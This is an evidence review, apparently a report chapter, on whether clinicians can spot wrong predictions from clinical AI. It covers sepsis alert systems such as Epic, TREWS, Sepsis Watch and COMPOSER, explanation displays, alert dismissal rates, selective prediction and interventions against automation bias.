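| Study | Participants | Task | Favourite display | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intubation displays | 206 clinicians | Interpret and rate three SHAP displays | Coloured grid | None reported |
| Brown, Oguss and colleagues | 39 nurses and physicians | Rank the inputs that made five patients high-risk | Contributions of inputs | None; all five patients looked high-risk |
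| Haas and colleagues | 12 cardiologists, two nurses and an internist | Discuss one patient's risk of worsening heart failure | SHAP chart, ranked first by 12 of 15 | None presented; one plausible case |
| Hou and Wang | 32 clinicians, mostly nurses | Rate explanations of whether four patients would die in hospital | Written reasons, ranked first by 15 | None identified to participants |

In a survey by Brown, Oguss and colleagues, clinicians read that the model had identified each patient as high-risk, then ranked the five inputs that best indicated the danger. They could change their ranking after each explanation. Explanations showing the inputs' contributions changed the rankings most and raised reported trust most. But the researchers never asked whether the patient really was at high risk, so participants could not record an override. The researchers had also created the synthetic patients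 by altering real records to raise the risk, so there were no real outcomes to check the predictions against.

Haas and colleagues asked whether an explanation helped clinicians recognise when to trust a prediction and when to be wary. Eleven of the 15 clinicians answered positively about SHAP, and 12 about counterfactuals. However, they had discussed only one patient, and two cardiologists had checked the explanations beforehand for plausibility. The clinicians were therefore predicting how well they would spot errors. Their answers are much like the Vienna physicians' trust ratings, from which we learned little about what those physicians did.

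The interviews were better at uncovering misunderstandings. The counterfactual display listed three alternative sets of blood results, and six of the 15 participants at first read them as one patient's results over time. A doctor who made that mistake on a ward might take hypothetical improvements for a real recovery. Another participant feared that a scenario with higher haemoglobin and lower risk would tempt someone to give an unnecessary blood transfusion.

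In Hou and Wang's survey, clinicians preferred explanations from a separate language model, which read the admission note and the predicted outcome, then wrote reasons for and against that outcome. No participant rated these reasons negatively for clarity or reasonableness. The least popular highlights came from the prediction model's own attention weights, which indicate how strongly it connects different words. These highlights often marked words such as "of" and "with", and 21 participants complained that the highlights had little to do with the outcome.

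Attention weights are an imperfect guide to why a model gave its answer, so the odd highlights may not have revealed a fault. But a hospital that followed these preferences would replace strange output from the model with sensible prose from another system. Before the survey, Hou and Wang had also removed explanations with obviously incorrect or irrelevant information. This made the comparison of formats fair, but it also removed the explanations most likely to make a clinician suspicious.

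### Reasons for overriding a prediction

Clinicians object when a factor looks medically implausible, as the negotiator did with the low blood urea. A cardiologist in Haas and colleagues' study dismissed one counterfactual because a sodium level of 155 would be "incompatible with life". That level is well above normal, but patients do survive it, so an expert's confident objection can be mistaken. Clinicians who reject a prediction because of an odd factor may also be rejecting a correct prediction. The first patient in the Australian interviews really was deteriorating, although one explanation listed three factors that did not match the alarm. An odd factor is a good reason to examine the patient before deciding what to do.

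If a factor is missing from an explanation chart, the model may not have used it, or it may have ranked too low to be shown. One of Sivaraman and colleagues' participants had assumed that a recommendation depended on central venous pressure (the pressure in the large veins near the heart), but the chart showed blood urea instead. The chart had room for only five inputs, so the pressure might have ranked sixth. Its absence was weak evidence that the model had not used it, and would be a poor reason to reject a surprising recommendation.

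The objection is much stronger when the clinician has information that the model never received. Eleven of the 24 participants wanted to gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to see whether her circulation would respond to fluid. The result could support the model's advice or count against it, so a clinician who acts on it has some chance of telling right advice from wrong. Pointing out only that the model lacks bedside information does not help, because that is true for every patient.

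Clinicians raised the problem of outdated values mainly when they asked to see trends. Haas and colleagues' participants wanted to know whether a blood result had risen steeply, and the Bristol staff wanted similar information about signs of recovery. Sivaraman and colleagues' system worked in four-hour blocks, and several clinicians were unwilling to commit to a risky treatment for that long. Suppose a score is high because of a low blood pressure reading from three hours ago, and the patient has since had fluid. A doctor who notices the time of the reading has a specific reason to doubt the score.

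Even so, dismissing the score could be a mistake, because the pressure may have fallen again. The doctor should take a new reading and rerun the model with it. If the score stays high, the old value was not the problem. Because doctors can check it this way, an outdated value is one of the safer reasons to doubt a score, provided the display shows when staff took each measurement. Brown, Oguss and colleagues' explanations did this, for example by giving the hour when a patient was receiving extra oxygen.

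Finally, a reason can be medically sound in general but wrong for a particular patient. A Bristol nurse pointed out that a blood pressure of 120/80 is normal for most people but abnormal for some. In the sepsis study, the model recommended a vasopressor and a little fluid for a 39-year-old woman with diabetes. One physician objected that her high blood sugar was probably making her lose a lot of fluid in her urine, so she needed more fluid and no vasopressor. Knowledge like this could expose an error, and the physician could check for the fluid loss by measuring her urine output.

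But clinicians also said a recommendation did not fit when it merely differed from what they usually do. Eight of the 24 expected the AI to follow the sepsis guidelines, which call for fluid before vasopressors. "We never jump straight to vasopressors," one said. Sivaraman and colleagues note that some evidence favours giving vasopressors early, so the model could have been right. Another participant did not find the system useful when it departed from their own practice.

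A clinician who applies that standard will reject every surprising prediction. Suppose the clinician and a model disagree about 100 patients, and the model is right about 60. By always keeping to the original judgement, the clinician avoids the model's 40 errors but also rejects its 60 correct predictions, so error discrimination in these cases is zero.

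## Explanations in systems already used on hospital wards

Hospital staff dismiss a large share of sepsis alerts, and in one system they dismissed false alerts much more often than true ones. The published figures can't show whether seeing the contributing factors helped them, because none of these studies compared the same alerts with and without those factors displayed. Staff also dismiss many alerts because they already know about the infection, not because they have spotted an error.

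### Three sepsis systems

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In an early evaluation, summarised by Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026) in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, this version flagged only 33% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Epic released a second version in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, although more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

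*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score passes the hospital's threshold. For the comparison, the researchers set each threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the patients who developed sepsis. Between 74% and 87% of the flags were false, compared with 86% to 93% for the original model at the same sensitivity.

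At these thresholds, about 2,960 of the 7,401 patients with sepsis got no flag before they met the criteria for sepsis. An explanation attached to an alert cannot help those patients. Wong and colleagues do not say whether staff saw the factors behind a score.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, shows clinicians feature explanations. It puts an icon beside the patient's name, and a clinician who clicks on it sees the estimated risks of sepsis and death, the patient's treatment status, and a list of the measurements the model used. Stars on the list mark the most important measurements but don't rank them (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*). The clinician can then confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives.

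Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch shows a coloured card for each emergency patient: black for those who already meet the criteria for sepsis, and red, orange and yellow for high, medium and low risk. The cards do not include the model's reasons. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes how a nurse elsewhere in the hospital reviews the charts of patients with black or red cards and phones the emergency physician with a summary of each patient.

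| | Epic, version 2 | TREWS | Sepsis Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 2023–2025 | 2018–2020 | 2019 |
| Contributing factors shown | Not described | Yes, with stars | No |
| Flagged patients without sepsis | 74–87% | 75% | Not reported |
| Evaluated alerts that staff dismissed | Not reported | 62% | Not reported |

The Sepsis Watch study consists of interviews with seven physicians and eight nurses, so it has no rates. According to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, Valan and colleagues more recently tested how well the model generalises to another health system, using 205,005 visits. They did not test what staff did with its warnings.

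### How well staff sorted the TREWS alerts

TREWS has the most useful record of dismissals because clinicians recorded their evaluations of most alerts. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) followed the system at five hospitals for two years. TREWS flagged 31,591 patients, and clinicians evaluated 28,243 of them (89%). The researchers later used the records to identify which patients had sepsis.

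They do not report error discrimination, but it can be worked out approximately from their totals:

| | Evaluated | Confirmed | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient had sepsis | About 7,600 | 5,388 (71%) | 29% |
| Patient did not have sepsis | About 20,600 | About 5,260 (25%) | 75% |

Clinicians dismissed 75% of the false alerts and 29% of the true ones. This error discrimination of about 45 percentage points is a good result for busy hospitals.

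We can't attribute any of this to the starred measurements, because every clinician had access to them. The clinicians could also examine the patient, wait for a blood test or ask a colleague.

The figure may also be too high, because the verdict can affect whether the patient later counts as having sepsis. The researchers' definition required organ dysfunction and orders that indicated a suspected infection. Doctors usually place such orders after confirming an alert but may not after dismissing one. If a doctor dismisses an alert and a patient with mild sepsis recovers without treatment, the alert will look false in the records and the dismissal correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their evaluation of Epic's model, because they could count only sepsis patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics.

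The true alerts that clinicians dismissed matter most for safety. To find the most likely mistakes, the researchers looked at patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and then needed at least four days of treatment, or treatment until they died or left for hospice or another hospital. Clinicians evaluated 2,463 alerts for these patients within three hours and dismissed 712 of them (29%). Some of these dismissals may have been right at the time, since the question was whether the patient had sepsis at that moment.

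Clinicians were more likely to dismiss these alerts when the patient was younger or lacked key symptoms of sepsis. This is a problem for feature explanations because an early warning is most valuable before the typical signs appear, when the explanation lists few factors that a clinician would recognise as sepsis. Once the signs are obvious, the list looks convincing, but the clinician probably doesn't need it. A Duke nurse described the same difficulty, saying that physicians would not treat patients whose vital signs were stable, although the system was meant to prompt action before they became unstable.

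TREWS partly avoided this by raising an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. Staff could then check the warning at the bedside, but they were alerted to some patients later.

Patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours had antibiotics ordered 1.85 hours sooner than the rest, after adjustment for other differences. Clinicians may confirm quickly when they already intend to treat, so this doesn't show that confirming an alert speeds up treatment. Two of the researchers and Johns Hopkins stand to earn money from the system through a licence to the company Bayesian Health.

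### Scores that rise because staff are already worried

A Duke physician told Sandhu and colleagues that every order for blood cultures led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The order meant the physician was considering an infection but was not worried enough to begin full sepsis treatment. If the order raised the score, the physician was being called about their own suspicion as though it were new evidence.

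The physician may have misjudged the cause. Doctors order cultures for patients with fevers and fast pulses, and those signs could have raised the score anyway. But doctors' actions do affect the scores of other models. The first Epic model used antibiotics as predictors, which Wong and colleagues list among the possible reasons for its poor performance. A model like that can appear to predict sepsis when its score only reflects that a doctor is already treating it. TREWS leaves out antibiotics but still uses other drugs and past procedures. Epic's version 2 also uses drugs and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

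Wong and colleagues tested how much version 2 depends on staff acting first by repeating their evaluation with only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. They measured how often the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it, where guessing would achieve 50%. The result fell only slightly, from 82–92% across the four health systems to 80–90%. Version 2 can therefore rank patients fairly well before staff place these orders, though an order could still push an individual patient's score over the threshold.

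A list of factors would reveal this if the order had its own entry. Suppose a hospital alerts staff at a risk of 20%, and a simple model produces this display:

| Input | Bar (log-odds) | Running total | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −3.0 | 5% |
| Temperature | +0.4 | −2.6 | 7% |
| Breathing rate | +0.3 | −2.3 | 9% |
| Blood cultures ordered | +1.2 | −1.1 | 25% |

The physician who ordered the cultures can see that the order caused the alert. If the order was a routine precaution, the risk is probably closer to 9%. If the physician ordered them because the patient looked grey and confused, 25% may be about right, but the alert adds little to what the physician already believed. In both cases, the bar stops the physician from counting the same suspicion twice. The order's influence doesn't make the prediction wrong, since patients whose doctors order cultures have sepsis more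 often than other patients.

An explanation can also show the influence of an order under a different label. A lactate result exists only because somebody ordered the test, and a model may learn that patients with a result are sicker than patients without one. The display would label this influence "lactate", and a clinician would assume that the prediction depended on the measured value.

TREWS assigns stars by replacing each measurement with the population average and checking how far the predicted risk moves. A star shows less than a bar because it doesn't show how much the measurement mattered, or whether it raised or lowered the risk. If two measurements carry nearly the same information, replacing either one may hardly change the prediction because the model still has the other. In that case neither gets a star, even if together they account for most of the score.

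### What 362 alerts changed

In *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019) studied a model that warned of severe sepsis and septic shock in patients outside intensive care at a Philadelphia teaching hospital. The model triggered 362 alerts during six weeks in late 2016. Within six hours of each alert, the researchers asked nurses and "providers" (physicians and other clinicians who direct treatment) whether it had affected what they did.

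The reported answers came from 180 nurses and 107 providers. These numbers are 50% and 30% of the 362 alerts, so they probably count completed surveys, and a nurse who completed surveys for three alerts would be counted three times.

| Answer within six hours | Nurses (180) | Providers (107) |
|---|---|---|
| The alert changed management | 30% | 9% |
| Found something new after the alert | 24% | 13% |
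| Thought the patient had sepsis | 13% | 40% |
| Did not change their view of the risk | 55% | 62% |
| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |

Nurses reported a change in management in about 54 answers and providers in ten. Providers did not change management after the other 91% of alerts, but they did not always think those alerts were wrong. They thought the patient had sepsis in 40% of cases, so in at least 31% they agreed that the patient was septic and still changed nothing, probably because treatment had already begun.

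An earlier conference abstract on the same system, *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, supports this reading. Staff who found alerts unhelpful complained that the triggers were irrelevant findings or abnormalities they already knew about. An explanation would help with the first complaint by showing that a finding was irrelevant, but it would only repeat the abnormalities staff already knew about.

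Some alerts may have come before the illness was apparent. According to the abstract, the share of providers who found the alert helpful rose from 13% at six hours to 33% at 48 hours, and the researchers suggest that providers came to agree with the warning as the illness developed. But only 30 of the 83 providers completed the second survey, and those who thought well of the alert may have been more willing to answer, which could also explain the rise.

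A dismissal therefore counts as a caught error only if the alert was false and the clinician recognised this. Clinicians may also dismiss a true alert because it came too late to be useful, or so early that the patient did not yet look ill. They may have acted without recording anything in the system, or clicked "dismiss" because it was quicker than completing the form.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that nurses in one hospital system screened sepsis alerts and forwarded about 55% of them to physicians. Without the outcomes of the patients whose alerts the nurses held back, we can't tell how many of those alerts were false.

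To count caught errors, a hospital would need to record why staff dismissed each alert, whether treatment had already started, and what later happened to the patient. Ginestra and colleagues collected part of this by asking staff, but half of the nurses and 70% of the providers did not answer, so the reported percentages may not describe the typical alert.

### Alert fatigue and time pressure

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after seeing too many. In April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan paused alerts from Epic's first model because nurses reported getting too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

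The problem remains with the newer model. Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. If a clinician spent two minutes reading each explanation and checking it against the notes, finding one case would take 42 to 70 minutes. Many of those alerts are repeats for the same patient. Silencing repeats for eight hours greatly reduces the number of alerts, but those that remain are no more accurate.

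TREWS didn't use pop-ups, and clinicians could keep working without responding to an alert. Even so, they were less likely to evaluate an alert within three hours if their unit had received many in the previous day. They were also more likely to dismiss a true alert in the evening or at night, even after Henry and colleagues accounted for differences between patients. The researchers suggest workload is the reason. If so, clinicians have the least time to read an explanation during the shifts when they are most likely to dismiss a true sepsis alert.

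Henry and colleagues interviewed twenty clinicians who used TREWS at one of the hospitals and found that a lack of time kept them from exploring features such as the starred measurements. The clinicians also didn't think that understanding the model's logic for a particular patient would change their decision. If they disagreed with the system, they relied on their own judgement. Some believed, wrongly, that it only checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits.

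They trusted TREWS for other reasons. They had watched how it behaved with different patients, colleagues had recommended it, and they had been able to question its developers. Several called it a second pair of eyes, and in the emergency department it helped them decide whom to see next. These clinicians worked at a hospital where the system was popular, so people who ignored it may have had different views. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of staff opinions, lists lack of transparency, false alarms and alert fatigue among the reasons some professionals distrust sepsis alerts.

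At Duke, one physician described the phone calls as "completely disruptive to workflow" and even less helpful when they brought no new information. Nurses sometimes waited an hour or two to reach a physician who was busy with an emergency. They learned to mention the tests and treatments already in the chart, to show that they had reviewed the patient before calling. This is also a form of explanation, and unlike a bar chart, it can include facts the model never received.

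### Trials on working wards

Two randomised trials tested whether sepsis alerts help, but neither tested the effect of explanations. In the SCREEN trial, described by Critical Care Reviews, staff on some wards saw an electronic alert, while on other wards the same alert ran without staff seeing it. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports a trial at one hospital in Thailand, where 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. None of the studies of Epic's model, TREWS or Sepsis Watch described here randomised explanations either.

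Such a trial looks feasible. A hospital could show every alert to all staff and display the contributing factors for a random half. If dismissal rates were like those for TREWS, the trial would need about 13,500 evaluated alerts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point rise in error discrimination. It would actually need more, because the same clinicians would judge many alerts. TREWS collected 28,243 evaluations in two years.

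### Rules that rely on clinician review

Regulators already give clinician review a formal role. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Under guidance that the Food and Drug Administration revised in January 2026, urgent decisions are a poor fit for this exemption because clinicians may not have time for that review. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, remain aware of automation bias and override the system. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses it lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products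 such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Neither the US exemption nor Article 14 sets a minimum share of wrong predictions that clinicians must catch.

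## Other ways of helping clinicians notice a wrong prediction

In experiments, hiding unreliable predictions and making people think before they accept advice have both reduced the harm from wrong advice. However, clinicians who saw a message in place of a hidden prediction left more patients untreated than they did without AI. In the best-known experiment on making people think first, the participants were members of the public choosing food. Some ideas that seem well suited to triage, such as listing the measurements a model is missing, are still mostly proposals.

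### Withholding unreliable predictions

Selective prediction means showing a model's prediction only when it is likely to be right. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested it on 259 clinicians in nine US states. As in their experiment with biased models, the patients had acute respiratory failure. Clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

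Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw the model's score for every diagnosis. The other 134 saw only some of the scores, with a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the rest. The researchers already knew the diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction. They also hid a few correct ones, about 11% of the hidden total, because a real error detector would make mistakes.

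| Treatment decisions | No AI | All predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed treatment but did not get it, where the model was wrong | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got treatment they did not need, where the model was wrong | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Accuracy where the model was right | 76% | 81% | 83% |

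Hiding the wrong predictions ended the excess of needless treatment but did not help patients who needed treatment. Clinicians who saw the wrongly low scores for these patients left 41% of them untreated. Clinicians who saw the message instead left 42% untreated, significantly more than the 31% without AI.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The researchers had tried to prevent this. Before continuing with the survey, clinicians had to tick a statement that the model might or might not consider the condition present, and that they should judge for themselves. Diagnoses with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily than the one without.

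The diagnoses shifted in the same direction. Hiding the wrong predictions almost restored diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, which was 63% without AI, 53% with the wrong predictions shown and 62% with them hidden. But with the predictions hidden, clinicians wrongly diagnosed a condition less often than they did without AI (21% against 28%) and missed a real one more often (46% against 39%). Neither difference is significant by itself, but both are what we would expect if seeing no prediction made a condition seem less likely.

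The rise in untreated patients was 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support and 2 points among those who had. Experience with decision support may teach clinicians what a missing score means. However, the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare these groups.

It would be easy to make the same mistake on a ward. If software sorts twenty patients by risk, a patient without a score may end up at the bottom of the list, among the patients with the lowest scores. A safer display might put her in a separate group and give a reason, such as "no score: no blood results for 12 hours". The experiment did not compare different messages, so this is only a suggestion. A missing triage score may be less misleading, because a triage score predicts one outcome instead of three. Jabbour and colleagues cite a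 wildlife conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which withholding a single prediction did reduce the harm from inaccurate AI.

A real detector of wrong predictions would also hide many helpful ones. In the experiment, hiding wrong predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 50% to 55%. If hiding a correct prediction loses the 5 points that clinicians gained from seeing it (76% to 81%), hiding predictions improves overall accuracy only when more than half of the hidden ones are wrong. These estimates are rough, but low confidence would not be enough reason to hide a prediction, because a model that is unsure of a yes-or-no answer is still right about half the time.

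### A sepsis score that can be "indeterminate"

COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed at the University of California San Diego, already withholds some of its scores. It compares each patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data resemble neither group closely enough, perhaps because of an entry error or too many missing values, it displays "indeterminate" instead of a score (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*).

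Labelling a result indeterminate addresses a kind of falsely low prediction that feature explanations handle badly. Shashikumar and colleagues warn that a patient with few measurements and no obvious signs of sepsis may get a low score, which could falsely reassure staff. But they say it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low score. They propose sorting indeterminate results by cause, so that missing data might lead to a recommendation to order blood tests.

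In hospital records, the software marked about 20% of predictions as indeterminate for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. If, for example, 2% of all predictions concern patients with sepsis, then only about 0.8% of the indeterminate ones do, so a clinician who finds the label mildly reassuring is right on average. But it is dangerous to treat the label as an assessment of an individual patient, because it means the software has set that patient's data aside as unfamiliar.

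In intensive care at a second hospital, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. Withholding predictions may not account for the whole reduction, because the models also differed in other ways. The share of alarms that were correct was nearly the same (24.3% against 23.0%), which is hard to reconcile with such a large fall in false alarms at the same sensitivity.

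*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports a 17% relative fall in in-hospital sepsis deaths when two emergency departments introduced COMPOSER. That result is for the whole system. To test the effect of withholding some scores, the hospital would have needed a comparison group of staff who saw every score.

### Showing how uncertain a score is

A milder option is to show the system's confidence alongside its prediction. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes a breast cancer experiment with an AI system that was right about 80% of the time. When the system's stated confidence was low, participants agreed with it less and took longer to decide, but their accuracy did not change significantly. When its stated confidence was high, they did slightly worse, possibly because they relied on the system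 too much.

Hedged wording can have a similar effect. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that it made people accept advice less often without making them more accurate. Neither account gives separate results for wrong and right advice, but the lack of improvement in accuracy suggests that people rejected some good advice along with the bad.

A risk score reflects uncertainty about what will happen to the patient, but not how much the score might change with better data. Suppose a patient has no lactate result, and one in nine patients like her have a high lactate. Her risk is 45% if her lactate is high and 8% if it is normal, which averages to about 12%. That average is below a review threshold of 30%, but a display that showed the range from 8% to 45% would give staff a reason to measure her lactate.

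*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) presents a prototype called SepsisLab that does something similar. It fills in missing laboratory values many times with plausible numbers, shows how widely the resulting scores vary, and ranks the missing tests by how much they would narrow that range. In tests on hospital records, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 79% of the time with no laboratory results and 90% of the time with all of them. It reached 89% with only the 9.6% of results that the software selected.

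Those figures show that a few well-chosen tests can improve the model. The evidence from clinicians is much more limited. The six who had helped with the design tried the prototype in sessions of about half an hour and liked it, but the researchers did not measure whether the clinicians caught more errors.

The rule that prompts extra tests may also miss falsely low scores. It uses Shannon entropy, −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted risk. Entropy is highest at 50% risk and depends only on the score, so two patients with a 12% risk have the same entropy even if one has complete results and the other has none. A rule based on the range of possible scores would distinguish between them.

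### Deciding before seeing the advice

One way to counter automation bias is to interrupt quick decisions with a cognitive forcing function, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied this idea from research on medical errors to advice from AI.

The study analysed answers from 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, sometimes with a statement of its confidence. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

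| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Suggestion and explanation with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, although participants still did much worse than people without AI. The steps did not improve overall accuracy, so participants probably lost some correct answers when the AI was right. Calculating from the totals gives an accuracy in those cases of about 72% without a forcing step and 67% with one. At these rates, a forcing step improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

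Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing steps, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works best. Adding a confidence statement did no better than the explanation alone. Every forcing step came with an explanation, so we can't tell whether the steps would have worked as well without one.

Participants found the designs with forcing steps more complex. When a suggestion was wrong, they tended to do worse with the designs they trusted and preferred. As with the chest X-ray displays, staff preferences would therefore be a poor basis for choosing a design.

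Clinicians know far more about patients than these participants knew about carbohydrates, so they should gain more from forming their own view first. The Vienna and Imperial physicians did this, but neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so neither measures the benefit. A nurse sorting twenty patients is unlikely to write down an estimate for each, so it would be more practical to ask for a judgement only before a few important decisions, such as discharging a patient from intensive care. Recording these judgements would also make it possible to count how often the score changed a clinician's mind.

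### Nudges and training

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that directs attention to doubtful advice. The researchers randomised 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six written cases with or without the prompt. All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

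The prompt showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each case, it also showed a traffic-light colour and an accuracy rating for the recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. Physicians who saw the prompt scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging, particularly because half the cases contained errors, but the preprint's abstract does not report results separately for wrong and right recommendations. If the prompt had no effect on the three correct cases, the gain on the other three would be about 15 points. If performance fell on the correct cases, the gain on the others would be larger. We also can't tell how much of the gain came from each part of the prompt.

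The traffic light differs from a feature explanation because it adds a second opinion. Other language models can process the same case and flag a diagnosis that does not fit. A second risk model would be less useful if it had the same inputs, because they would not include the seizure or the beta-blocker. Hospitals could base the light on recorded error rates for similar patients, but the trial does not show that this different intervention would work.

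Training alone does not stop physicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians diagnosed six invented cases after completing a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which were error-free for one group and included deliberate, clinically important errors for the other. About 70% of the physicians consulted them, and those in the group with errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

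All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. But the trial does show that physicians were still vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, even when they were free to ignore the tool.

Both trials used diagnoses from a language model, which limits how far their results apply to risk scores. A physician can check a written diagnosis against the case notes, but can't check a risk score that way. Physicians also chose whether to consult ChatGPT, while risk scores often appear unrequested. The tendency to accept wrong advice probably extends to risk scores, since clinicians also followed biased scores for respiratory failure. There is less reason to expect that a similar prompt beside a risk score would produce a 7.6-point gain.

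### Learning from what happens to patients

Clinicians might learn to distrust a faulty system by watching what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with a fictional disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

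The labels were unrelated to whether patients recovered. In one experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the other, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Effective drug: judged effectiveness out of 100 | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
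| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: judged effectiveness out of 100 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

Only the 105 physicians in the experiment with the effective drug rated the AI system's reliability. Their average rating was 3.65 out of 5, and those who rated it higher did not follow its labels significantly more closely.

As with asthma and pneumonia, treatment decisions helped make the wrong classification look right. With the effective drug, physicians treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones, so we would expect about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second to recover. To see that the labels were wrong, a physician had to leave out the untreated patients and compare the treated ones, who recovered at the same rate in both groups.

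Physicians had reason to put some belief in the labels, because with only 60 patients, even the right comparison would have had a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. But that uncertainty does not justify their judgment that the useless drug was moderately effective, since just as many patients recovered without it.

Physicians on a ward know much more about their patients, and Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying results from such an artificial task to real decisions. But feedback on a ward is also much worse. When a patient with a high score goes to intensive care and recovers, it may be unclear whether the score was wrong or the treatment worked. A clinician who trusted a low score may be off shift when the patient deteriorates two days later.

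Hospitals should therefore not count on staff to discover a model's faults through experience. Analysts can compare scores with outcomes across thousands of patients, accounting for treatment, and tell staff what they find. People seem to respond to a visible track record. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a system's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance more than its stated confidence did. However, staff cannot tell from an overall accuracy figure which predictions to doubt.

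### Displays built for checking

A display could help with this by giving clinicians facts they can verify, or information that the model's inputs do not contain:

| Possible cause of a wrong score | What the display could add | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An old or mistaken value | When staff took the measurement, and whether it came from a monitor, a laboratory or manual entry | Proposal |
| A missing value | Which inputs are missing and how far they could move the score | Six clinicians liked SepsisLab; no measure of errors caught |
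| Information the model never receives | A short list of what the model leaves out, such as current drugs | Proposal |
| A type of patient for whom the model often fails | The model's accuracy for similar patients | Tests on datasets, not on clinicians |

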